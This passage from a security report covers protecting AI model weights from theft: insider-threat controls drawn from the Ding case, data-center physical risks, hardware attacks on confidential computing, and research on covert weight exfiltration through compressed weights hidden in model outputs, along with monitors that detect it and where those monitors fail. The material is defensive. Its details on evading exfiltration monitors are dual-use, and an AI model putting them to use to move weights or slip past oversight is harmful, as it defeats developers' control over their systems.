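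People in those roles then need to know how to recognize a recruitment approach, because it can look much like ordinary job hunting. Ding started talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to several companies, and one of them, Rongshu, offered him a post as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Two months after the offer, Rongshu's chairman asked whether Ding knew Google's internal document library and invited him to tell the staff about it. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once an employee had left. He was only partly right, because an engineer can take general skills to a new job, but the law can protect a trade secret even if he carries it out in his head. A good briefing would explain this and name someone to call when a friendly contact starts asking questions like the chairman's.

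Vetting means checking that people are who they claim to be and looking for conflicts of interest. A company can confirm degrees and past jobs, ask about outside businesses, and phone referees through their employers' main numbers. Calling the main number guards against faked references. Prosecutors say that when MiraclePlus asked Ding for references, he gave it an email address he had set up in the name of a Google vice president. Vetting at hiring probably wouldn't have stopped him, because he had worked for two well-known chip-design firms and contacted the recruiter more than a year after joining Google. A company therefore needs to repeat the checks when someone moves into a sensitive role, and every few years after that.

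The playbook should also limit what each person can know. Google did this, but too loosely. A company can grant access for one project at a time, set it to expire, and withdraw most of an employee's access as soon as they resign. Two days after Ding resigned, he was still trying to open internal documents, and Google's system blocked only some of these attempts.

The weights need a stricter rule. The system should hold any request to copy or move them until a second authorized person approves it, and no administrator should be able to switch the rule off alone. Approval can become a formality, since people may approve each other's requests as a favor, just as Google employees scanned each other's badges. This is less likely if requests are rare, if the approver has to read a stated reason, and if the approver doesn't work for the person asking. Two-person approval doesn't work for documents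 that hundreds of engineers read every day.

Staff in sensitive roles should report outside jobs, approaches from foreign officials or talent programs, and trips abroad, and should travel with a laptop that has no research on it. Google told employees to report remote work from foreign countries and automatically limited network access from China, but Ding still spent almost five months there in 2022 and 2023 without telling Google about Rongshu. Because thieves don't report their contacts, the company has to compare the reports with its own login and badge records.

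Unusual access is hard to pick out from ordinary activity. Google's software tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices. If one in 10,000 set off a false alarm, investigators would have 600 cases to check every day. Alerts work better when they combine several signs, such as an engineer opening far more documents than colleagues in the same job and also uploading files to a personal account. Once an alert looks serious, investigators should search the person's whole history, which Google failed to do on December 8. Copying of model weights should be easier to spot than Ding's copying, because weights run to terabytes and few people have a reason to move them.

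Security staff should also sweep offices for listening devices. RAND's SL3 calls for sweeps perhaps once a month, but a monthly schedule could have left the OpenAI recorder in place for weeks. Rooms where executives discuss research need more frequent checks, a log of who enters, and as few accessible USB ports as possible.

Finally, the company should decide in advance who will call the FBI and when. It should preserve the logs, avoid warning the suspect, and lock accounts and devices at the same time. Google locked Ding's account hours before his laptop, and he used the gap to delete files. The call has to come early because a suspect may be about to leave the country. Ding was a day away from his flight when agents searched his house, and prosecutors say Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for three days after his arrest.

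### Where companies need the government

A company can do most of this on its own, but it can't tell whether a recruiter works for an intelligence service. The FBI or the NSA might know, but their knowledge may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and a careless warning could expose the source. An agency can remove the sensitive details before it warns the company, or give the full account to an employee with a security clearance.

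The law limits the background checks that companies can run. A company can pay a commercial firm to look at court records and past employment, but it has no access to intelligence files, and private employers generally can't search the FBI's criminal records unless a law allows it for their industry. Most also can't use lie detectors to screen staff, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids it. Government investigators can check more, but normally only for people who need a security clearance.

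A government agency has to sponsor each security clearance, and the person must need classified information. Clearances normally go only to US citizens. Clearing a few of a company's security officers would let agencies warn the company properly and would hardly affect research.

Requiring security clearances for everyone who works near the weights would be a much bigger step. It would exclude nearly all noncitizens, and the government would need a legal basis for it, since a private company's weights are not classified information. Clearances also fail sometimes. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

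### Objections to stricter controls

American AI companies depend heavily on researchers born abroad, many of them in China. If the companies treat these people as suspects, some will leave, and a few may go to work for the states the companies fear. This happened with Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer educated in the United States, who left for China during the anti-communist scare of the 1950s and helped it develop its first satellite and first intercontinental missile. One of Ding's employees brought up Qian's story in a message to him, and Ding asked to drop the subject.

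Security rules are best based on employees' roles and conduct instead of their nationality. Two-person approval, for example, applies to engineers wherever they come from. This approach is also more secure, because people steal out of greed or anger too, and a program that monitored only foreigners would miss most of them.

The law supports the same conclusion. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law forbids much discrimination by citizenship. Both make exceptions where the government imposes security requirements, but a company that decided on its own to stop hiring Chinese engineers couldn't rely on those exceptions.

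Critics also have reason to distrust the government here. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022, included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Law360 also reported that in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

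A duty to report foreign contacts falls mostly on people with families abroad, even if it applies to everyone, so neutral rules don't fully answer the complaint. Companies can reduce the burden by exempting ordinary family calls and asking only about contacts that matter, such as foreign officials, paid outside work and requests for confidential information.

Relatives abroad are a harder problem, because a foreign intelligence service can threaten them and even a loyal employee may give in. Refusing to hire anyone with family in China would exclude many honest people, probably illegally, and would not prevent bribery. It makes more sense to ensure that no employee can copy the weights alone, since someone who can't deliver them is less useful to a blackmailer. Staff should also be able to report threats in confidence without losing their jobs. The FBI can then advise them, although it can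 do little to protect a family in Beijing or Riyadh.

Researchers also object, rightly, that these controls will slow them down, because every approval takes time and compartments make it harder to combine useful ideas. The controls are much easier to justify for the weights than for ordinary research notes. Ding's files were closer to research notes, so a company that protects only its weights risks another theft like his.

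The last objection is that a company could turn these tools on its critics. An employee who gathers documents to show that a model is dangerous looks much like a thief in the access logs, and staff who know this may keep quiet. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some protection by allowing a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But many worries about AI safety involve no violation, so the company also needs an internal channel for them and a written promise that using it won't trigger a security investigation. Employees are unlikely to believe that promise if the people who read the logs report to the executives whom a complaint would embarrass.

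## Gladstone AI's inspection of data centers and the risk from physical access

Ding took files from Google over the internet, but someone with physical access to the machines has other ways to attack them. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI security, spent a year investigating these and published its findings in April 2025 as *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It concluded that existing data centers could not stop a foreign state from stealing or wrecking what was inside, and that companies probably could not fix this once a site was built.

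Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote the report, asked what it would take to protect a government-backed project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They therefore held commercial data centers to the standard of a weapons program, and the data centers predictably fell short.

### What the brothers reported

The brothers interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and executives of firms that build data centers. In November 2024 they visited a data center that housed AI clusters for a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. With them were former special forces personnel who, according to TIME, specialize in cyberespionage. These specialists asked who had made the fire alarms and which company had constructed the building. They found the site's security uneven. For example,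 staff made it hard to photograph the server halls but left something else easy, which the brothers redacted from the public version of their report.

Their best-known claim is about sabotage. One former soldier estimated that an attacker could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The brothers asked the site's head of security how long it would take to get running again, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least." They valued the site at more than $2 billion. They also wrote that simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack, and that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

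The brothers argue that sabotage can also make theft easier, because a company in a race would have to move its work to a less secure site after an attack. This assumes the company has no second site with equally good protection. The brothers concede that the argument fails if nobody is racing.

The brothers also told TIME about two real attacks that are not in the public report, which they had learned of in conversations with national security officials and data center operators. In one, someone attacked a top US technology company's AI data center and stole intellectual property. In the other, someone attacked a particular component at a similar site, which would have shut the entire site for months if the attack had succeeded.

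Many data center parts come mostly or only from China, and some are on back order for years. According to Harris and Harris, the great majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that a saboteur could use as a back door. China also makes many of the spares, so it could keep a damaged site offline by shipping them late. The brothers predicted that deliveries to American sites would mysteriously slow as China diverted equipment to its own sites.

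### How far to believe it

Outsiders can't check any of these main claims, because the brothers removed the component and the method, reasonably, to avoid helping an attacker. The $20,000 figure is one man's estimate, and it assumes the attacker already has the necessary parts. The repair time is an estimate another man gave when asked on the spot, and it would presumably be shorter if the company kept a spare. The public text mentions no trial of the attack.

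The evidence for the two incidents is even weaker. TIME is the only public source for them, and its article gives no dates, companies or culprits. It is unclear whether the stolen property included model weights.

Some statements that outsiders can check are too strong. The brothers wrote that a former Google engineer, evidently Ding, had "siphoned" trade secrets to Chinese firms, but prosecutors never showed that he had. They cite a Christian Broadcasting Network story for the claim that Chinese-made transformers have contained back-door electronics. They also repeat what AI company insiders had told them earlier, that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but RAND knew of only one or two permanent leaks. The insiders could still be right, since states don't announce their successes, but nobody has published evidence that they are.

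Gladstone's government work probably helped it gain access. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, credits that work for the "extraordinary inside access" behind the report. Arnold, a political scientist, relies on the findings but does not confirm them independently. The same work gives Gladstone a financial interest in what it finds, because a firm that advises governments on AI security can sell more when governments are worried. The brothers offer private briefings several times in the report.

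Others in the field agree with Gladstone's general warning. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that Chinese intelligence services were far more capable. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading AI companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. OpenAI disputed a former researcher's account, included in the Gladstone report, of two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy its weights. The company told TIME that the claims were unclear and appeared outdated.

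Later events support the concern about physical attack, but not the estimated cost. Around the start of March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Commercial data centers are evidently targets in war, but an open military attack tells us little about whether a small team could quietly and cheaply disable a site in Virginia.

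### Ways to reach the machines

Most physical routes into a cluster are more ordinary than an armed raid. A data center needs electricians, cooling engineers, cleaners, delivery drivers and manufacturers' repair staff, and any of them could plug in a small malicious device. The company can check identities, escort visitors, search bags, lock each rack and point cameras at the aisles as well as the doors. Escorts have to understand the work, because replacing a memory module looks much the same whether or not the new module has been tampered with.

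Data can also leave the building on discarded drives. A large cluster has thousands of drives, some are always failing, and a failed drive can still hold readable pieces of a checkpoint. Those pieces leave with the drive if the company returns it under warranty or sells it as old equipment. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm $35 million. The firm had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to get rid of old drives and servers, and some turned up on an internet auction site with customers' details still on them. Developers can address this risk cheaply by encrypting every drive, keeping the keys somewhere else, and shredding dead drives on site.

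A state can also tamper with equipment before it arrives, either at the factory or in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the NSA had opened shipments of network equipment to install implants. Harris and Harris write that screening hardware when it arrives helps, but is not enough against a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to the installation.

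No AI company can do that soon. When the brothers wrote, nearly all the capacity for packaging AI chips, which joins the processor to its memory, was in Taiwan. Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on SL5, argues that there is no time to bring the supply chain home and that engineers have to add controls that make up for parts they can't trust. This seems more realistic. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes one such control for processors assembled from several smaller chips. A trusted domestic factory would make the base layer that connects the chips, and monitors in that layer would block forbidden traffic between them. The base layer can be made with old, cheap methods, so domestic production is plausible, but engineers have to design the layer into the processor from the start.

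Management controllers, the small extra processors that let administrators run a server remotely, pose a particular supply-chain risk. They work even when the server is off, and they can read the firmware that connects its hardware to the operating system. According to Harris and Harris, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's supply, and its chips are in every one of Nvidia's DGX servers. A single flaw or implant could therefore affect much of the industry, and an intruder could exploit it over a network without entering the building. In June 2025 CISA added a flaw in widely used controller firmware from the American company AMI to its list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

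Operators can put the controllers on a separate network that few administrators can reach and reject firmware without a valid signature. The brothers also want a simple American-made replacement that outsiders can audit, with government purchase guarantees to create demand for it.

### Signals that leak

Attackers can spy on a computer through side channels, such as its power use, sound, vibration or electromagnetic waves, without opening the machine. Security agencies use the name TEMPEST for both spying on such emissions and the defenses against it.

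Side channels could leak the key that encrypts a model's weights, even though they are usually considered too slow to leak the weights themselves. Suppose a spy outside a server hall could collect 1,000 bits per second, a figure chosen only for illustration. Collecting two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years, but collecting a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. With the key, the spy could read any encrypted copy of the weights he obtained another way.

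Harris and Harris also consider it plausible that some states can steal weights directly through side channels under certain conditions, but they redacted their reasons. The only evidence they could share is a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. This is a real leak, but stealing weights would require extracting terabytes of numbers, far more data than a description of an architecture. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), published physical attacks on language-model systems have mostly, if not entirely, involved ordinary chips. The public evidence therefore supports protecting keys and architectures, but doesn't settle whether states can steal weights through side channels.

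### Attacks on confidential computing

RAND urged AI companies to adopt confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory modules. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed statement that a remote customer can use to check that the chip is genuine and protected, and which software it is running. A developer can keep its weights encrypted and release the key only to machines that pass this check.

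In autumn 2025, university researchers defeated both protections with small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot. They exploited server processors' use of deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text as long as the key stays the same. An eavesdropper who can't read the text can still see when it repeats and sometimes work out what it stands for.

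Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, a circuit board that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven reported that it broke the protections of both Intel and AMD servers and left no trace. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers suggested that rogue cloud employees, technicians or police might use such a device, or that someone might tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. Battering RAM and a related attack called WireTap work only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

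An attack called TEE.fail removed that limit in October 2025 by working on the newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building their equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted the key behind Intel's attestations from a fully updated machine with fifth-generation Xeon processors, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

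Researchers passed the attestation check while running AI software with no protection. They did this by combining a forged Intel attestation with a genuine Nvidia one from a different computer, without breaking into Nvidia's GPUs. A developer that relied on that check alone could give an attacker's machine the key to its weights.

One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, but the attack also requires control of the server's operating system, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) points out. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. The experiments extracted keys and other secrets, not the weights of a large model. While a GPU is working, the weights are in memory inside its package, which a board in a memory slot can't reach.

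According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's system encrypts the links between processors and GPUs and protects weights the whole time they are in use. GPU memory is still a weak point because, according to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights inside it are not encrypted. Instead, the hardware controls which software may read them, because encrypting and decrypting at every step would slow the chip too much.

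Some attacks on confidential computing don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The paper concerns one older generation of chips, but the keys used to authenticate each processor depend on that secret.

The chipmakers responded that they had never promised to stop attacks that use these circuit boards. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk.

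The technical documents do support the chipmakers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD designed its system on the assumption that the cloud company's software may be hostile, but that whoever hosts the hardware won't attack it physically. In most clouds, the same company runs the software and hosts the hardware. But buyers could easily have missed that physical attacks were excluded. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed its system protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic had written that such hardware included protections against physical attacks.

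According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proper repair means changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so machines already installed will never get it. Intel told Goodin that full protection would significantly increase the cost of ownership. In the meantime, customers can require proof that a server is in a guarded building, or accept only particular processors they know are in one. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services are adopting both measures.

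Confidential computing is still worth having because it protects against remote intruders and dishonest administrators. But it depends on guards and locks to keep attackers away from the hardware. It also depends on the government of the country where the cluster is located. Goodin notes that officials could order a cloud company to carry out such an attack on its own machines.

### What has to come before construction

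An existing site can adopt many of these defenses, but some have to be in the plans for the building or the chip.

| Route | What an existing site can add | What has to be designed in |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and contractors | Escorts, searches, locked racks, cameras | A remote site, and a layout that keeps repair crews for power and cooling out of the server halls |
| Failed and retired drives | Encryption, shredding on site | Nothing |
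| Tampered parts | Inspection, several suppliers, a stock of spares | Processors that police untrusted chips, and power equipment from trusted makers |
| Management controllers | A separate network, signed firmware | A trusted controller in the server's design |
| Side channels | Added noise and time delays, fiber-optic cable instead of copper | Shielding, and space between the servers and the walls |
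| Boards in memory slots | Locked racks, proof of location, lists of approved processors | Stronger memory encryption in the processor |

Companies replace AI servers every few years, so they can install a better processor or controller with the next generation in the same building. The walls, the ventilation ducts and the distance to the nearest road will probably stay the same through several generations of servers.

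The warning about retrofitting existing data centers mainly concerns side channels. Harris and Harris write that protection against TEMPEST would need a "fully redesigned campus footprint", with the servers set back from inner and outer walls. They knew of several teams studying whether an existing data center could reach the necessary level of security, and those teams had tentatively concluded that it could not. An AI security expert told the brothers that SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years to implement, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets". The brothers thought that even Stargate, OpenAI's building program, was probably vulnerable to the same attacks.

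The teams are unnamed and their work is unpublished, but the conclusion is believable for the highest level of protection. Governments install shielded rooms in existing buildings, but a hall with tens of thousands of chips is much harder to shield because it needs large openings for power, cooling and cables, and signals can escape through each one. The company can't shield only part of the hall, because a big training run spreads the weights across all of it.

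A site that can't reach SL5 can still use everything in the middle column of the table and limit outgoing data. A developer could keep such sites for models whose theft would matter less, so "stranded" is too strong a word. The most dangerous models would then need a purpose-built site, which takes well over a year to construct.

Companies can't design such a site on their own because the TEMPEST standards are classified. Someone from an intelligence agency has to review the plans before construction starts. Harris and Harris recommend this review. They also suggest that the government pay for small prototypes, starting with one GPU or a group of eight, so that red teams can attack them before anyone builds at full scale.

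The government can also offer builders incentives to improve security. IFP (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that builders who do so get faster permits and priority for scarce transformers and gas turbines. The government would grant that priority under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. *Compute in America*, a talk on secure clusters, describes a similar deal, with faster energy development in return for adequate protection. The government has much less to offer owners of finished sites, who already have permits and power.

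## Experiments on moving model weights out over a network

An intruder who breaks in remotely has to send the weights out over the network too. Because the weights are so large, the company has a chance to notice the theft and stop it.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed that a company cap the total data leaving the machines that run its model. A low enough cap would prevent even an intruder who controlled those machines from sending out the weights, while still letting customers get their answers. The author, who said he had no expertise in security, estimated about a 25 percent chance that the idea would cheaply rule out theft over the network and about a 60 percent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defense.

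### How long a theft takes

The number of days a thief needs to steal a model's weights is the size of the weights divided by the amount of data the thief can send out undetected each day.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the service running it sends users 1 terabyte of answers a day. If 1 percent of that output could hide stolen data, a thief could move 10 gigabytes a day and would need 200 days to take all the weights. Compressing the weights tenfold would cut this to 20 days. If the company then began checking its outputs and reduced the hidden share a hundredfold, the theft would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, by which time the model would be worth little.

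The share of output that can hide data is the hardest number to determine, because there is no known case to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND counted were apparently not thefts in this sense. Researchers have therefore measured parts of the problem in the laboratory and estimated the rest.

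### Shrinking the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how small a thief could make a model's weights. Developers already compress models two- to fourfold to reduce running costs, but they need the compressed model to work well immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later with extra training on other machines.

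Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker has already broken into a server that answers users. The attacker can read the unencrypted weights but cannot plug in a drive. The company inspects outgoing traffic, so the stolen data has to leave inside ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the attacker controls. Each day there is a small, fixed chance that the company notices. Brown and colleagues tested the compression on real models, but they calculated the rest and did not move any weights out of a working data center.

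The main tests used two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Approximate compression | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
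| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model, compressed to 1.15 bits, lost less than two points on a multiple-choice exam after repair training on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training data. At the same size, a standard compression method did no better than guessing. But the repaired model became clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text, and a multiple-choice exam can miss that kind of damage.

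The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at about elevenfold compression. It got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison isn't fair, and a state with plenty of chips could do far more. Still, the paper overstates its results when it describes compression of 16 to 100 times as having "minimal trade-offs". The upper end of that range depends on Llama-3-70B, a bigger model from Meta, which the researchers compressed 160 times with little change in the weights. They didn't have the computing power to test whether the compressed model still worked. A company planning its defenses should probably assume that a thief can manage tenfold compression, and perhaps thirtyfold, but hundredfold compression is unproven.

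To estimate the effect on a theft, Brown and colleagues imagined a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters taking up 3.6 terabytes. They assumed 100 million daily users, of which the thief controls 200,000, and supposed that a tenth of the output to those accounts could carry stolen data. They set compression at 32 times and the chance of detection at 0.1 percent a day. Their formula then gives these results:

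| What an average user receives | Time for full weights | Time for compressed weights | Chance of finishing unnoticed, full and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% and 83% |
| Text and an image a day | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% and 99.6% |
| Text, an image and half an hour of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours | 99% and nearly 100% |

The paper's main claim, that compression cuts a theft from months to days, fits the middle row. If the service sends only text, the thief still needs half a year. Pictures and sound make theft easier because they take up much more data than text, so a company could protect its language model by generating those on separate machines, joined to the model's machines by a low-bandwidth connection.

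The chance of detection matters about as much as compression. If the daily chance were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the thief in the first row would finish the 188-day theft only about 15 percent of the time. The true daily chance is unknown. The formula also ignores that a thief who moves more data is easier to spot, and that compressing a huge model on a hacked server uses computing power, which someone might notice. Both would help the company.

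### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues also tried three defenses that alter the weights themselves. The first was extra training to make a model harder to compress. It increased the difficulty by only 3 to 10 percent, which makes little difference against a thief who can compress the weights tenfold.

The second defense regularly rearranges the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer. Restoring a whole model was much harder, so the defense may still slow a thief down.

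They preferred the third defense, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the researchers could still read it without errors after further training. If a stolen model turned up abroad, investigators could use the label to learn which data center it came from and roughly when, which would be valuable to the FBI. But the label can't stop a theft, and it only helps if someone gets hold of the stolen weights. The durability test was also mild, using 1.2 million tokens of training, about a thousandth of what the researchers used to repair their smaller compressed model. They did not test whether a thief could remove the label on purpose.

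### Checking the answers

A more promising approach is to reduce the share of output that can hide data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) does this by running the model a second time. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so the same question and seed should produce the same answer. The company logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample. If a hacked server has changed words to carry data, its answers won't match the re-run.

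Even answers that nobody has tampered with don't match perfectly when the model is rerun, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, rounding could have changed the choice of only about 2 percent of tokens. An intruder who wants to stay hidden can make only changes that rounding could explain.

On Qwen3-30B, the largest model in the study, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity available for hidden data, which slows a thief down more than 200 times. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This is the worst case, and a real thief would probably take longer. However, the 200-fold figure assumes that a thief could use all of the output if there were no check. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief could use only a tenth, and the same check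 would slow that thief by roughly 20 times.

The check takes fairly little computing power because the second server looks at only some of the traffic and reads each finished answer in one pass, which is at least three to five times more efficient than writing it word by word. It also catches ordinary software bugs. But the company has to keep the checking server, the logs and the random choice of samples out of the intruder's reach, which is hard if the intruder has already taken over its other machines. Rinberg and colleagues suggest almost completely disconnecting the checking server from the network. They also point out that the check only detects hidden data, so to prevent a theft the company has to act on the warnings, for instance by holding back suspicious answers and generating them again.

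The 2025 study scored individual tokens but left open when the company should raise an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the obvious rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first token the older system classed as dangerous. On all four models tested, the rule missed the theft when the intruder didn't know the seeds, and it raised a false alarm on every stream of honest traffic.

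Their own monitor adds up weak evidence across answers, and they designed it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 percent, however long it runs. It caught the same intruder every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, with no false alarms.

Results were mixed against an intruder who knew the seeds. The monitor always caught the faster leaks on two of the models. On Qwen3-30B it caught none within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, the intruder would need more than 500 trillion tokens to move 2 terabytes, or more than 50 trillion after tenfold compression, but fewer than 9,000 to move a 256-bit encryption key. The monitor is therefore much better at protecting weights than small secrets, and companies should keep their seeds as secret as their passwords. They also have to recalibrate the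 monitor whenever the software or the mix of users' questions changes, because its guarantee about false alarms holds only for traffic similar to what it was calibrated on.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM*, a June 2026 paper from the Georgia Institute of Technology, deals with an earlier step in the theft, copying the weights out of a chip's memory. Standard software stores the weights in large, orderly blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong to which part of the model. The Georgia Tech software scatters the blocks and keeps the record of their locations secret. It also fills idle capacity on the link between the processor and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows any copying through that link.

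The researchers attacked their own system using copies of its memory. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without the defense, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. They also simulated spying on the link between processor and GPU to steal a small program that sorts inputs into two classes. The stolen copy was right about 90 percent of the time without the defense and about 50 percent with it, which is no better than guessing.

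The researchers measured no slowdown in normal running on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte because of the extra traffic, and scattering the blocks took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Operators can repeat the scattering while the model runs to frustrate someone who keeps watching, but doing this often slows the service. By comparison, earlier studies cited in the paper put the delay from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20 percent.

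But this defense assumes that the server running the model has not been compromised. The thief imagined by Brown and colleagues has already taken over that server and could read the map. The software is meant to stop other attackers, such as another customer of the same cloud company or a technician with a probe. The researchers tested it only against adapted versions of known attacks and say that determined attackers may find ways around it.

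More robust protection would have to come from hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank work on AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, similar to the one RAND suggested in 2024, came eighth.

### Limits on outgoing data

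Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights, as one of more than 100 security measures. The security systems can block traffic if an unusually large amount of data starts to leave. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

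In a longer report, Anthropic called the limits experimental and described them as a step towards possibly keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting them up had an immediate benefit, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Neither document gives a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't put it into the formula. The security standard that includes the limits also did not cover states that specifically target the company.

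OpenAI has described a different approach. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that it denied internal systems internet access by default and had physically cut off parts of its infrastructure from outside networks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reported that systems needed explicit approval to go online. Such rules work well for machines that don't need outside connections, but they can't be applied to a server that handles requests from the public.

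For servers like that, the company needs a cap on volume, preferably one that an intruder can't change with software. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that physically limits the outgoing rate, so that the limit holds even if the company fails to detect the theft. Sending 2 terabytes over a link limited to one megabit per second would take about 185 days. Tenfold compression would cut that to less than three weeks, so a company that bases its cap on the size of the original file will set it too high.

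A popular service can't run over such a narrow link. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million users receive about 3 terabytes of text a day, nearly as much data as the model itself. The company can reduce this by compressing the answers before they leave. Redwood Research suggested putting a weaker model, one whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the barrier. The protected side then has to send only what the weaker model couldn't predict.

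In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reduce the data needed to convey answers from Anthropic's models. Asking the model for a shorter rewrite and then compressing the text reduced answers to about 3 percent of their original size, which would turn 3 terabytes a day into about 90 gigabytes. In a more extreme version, a small model outside the barrier works on a problem and gets ten yes-or-no answers from a strong model inside, so only ten bits leave. With this help, the small model solved between 7 and 72 percent, depending on the test, of the problems that it had previously failed and the strong model could solve.

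The strong model accounts for only part of that gain. The small model did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from giving it more time to think. The 72 percent figure is also based on only 12 problems. The ten-bit method isn't ready to replace a normal service, but ordinary compression of answers could already allow a cap several times tighter.

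### Training clusters and other ways out

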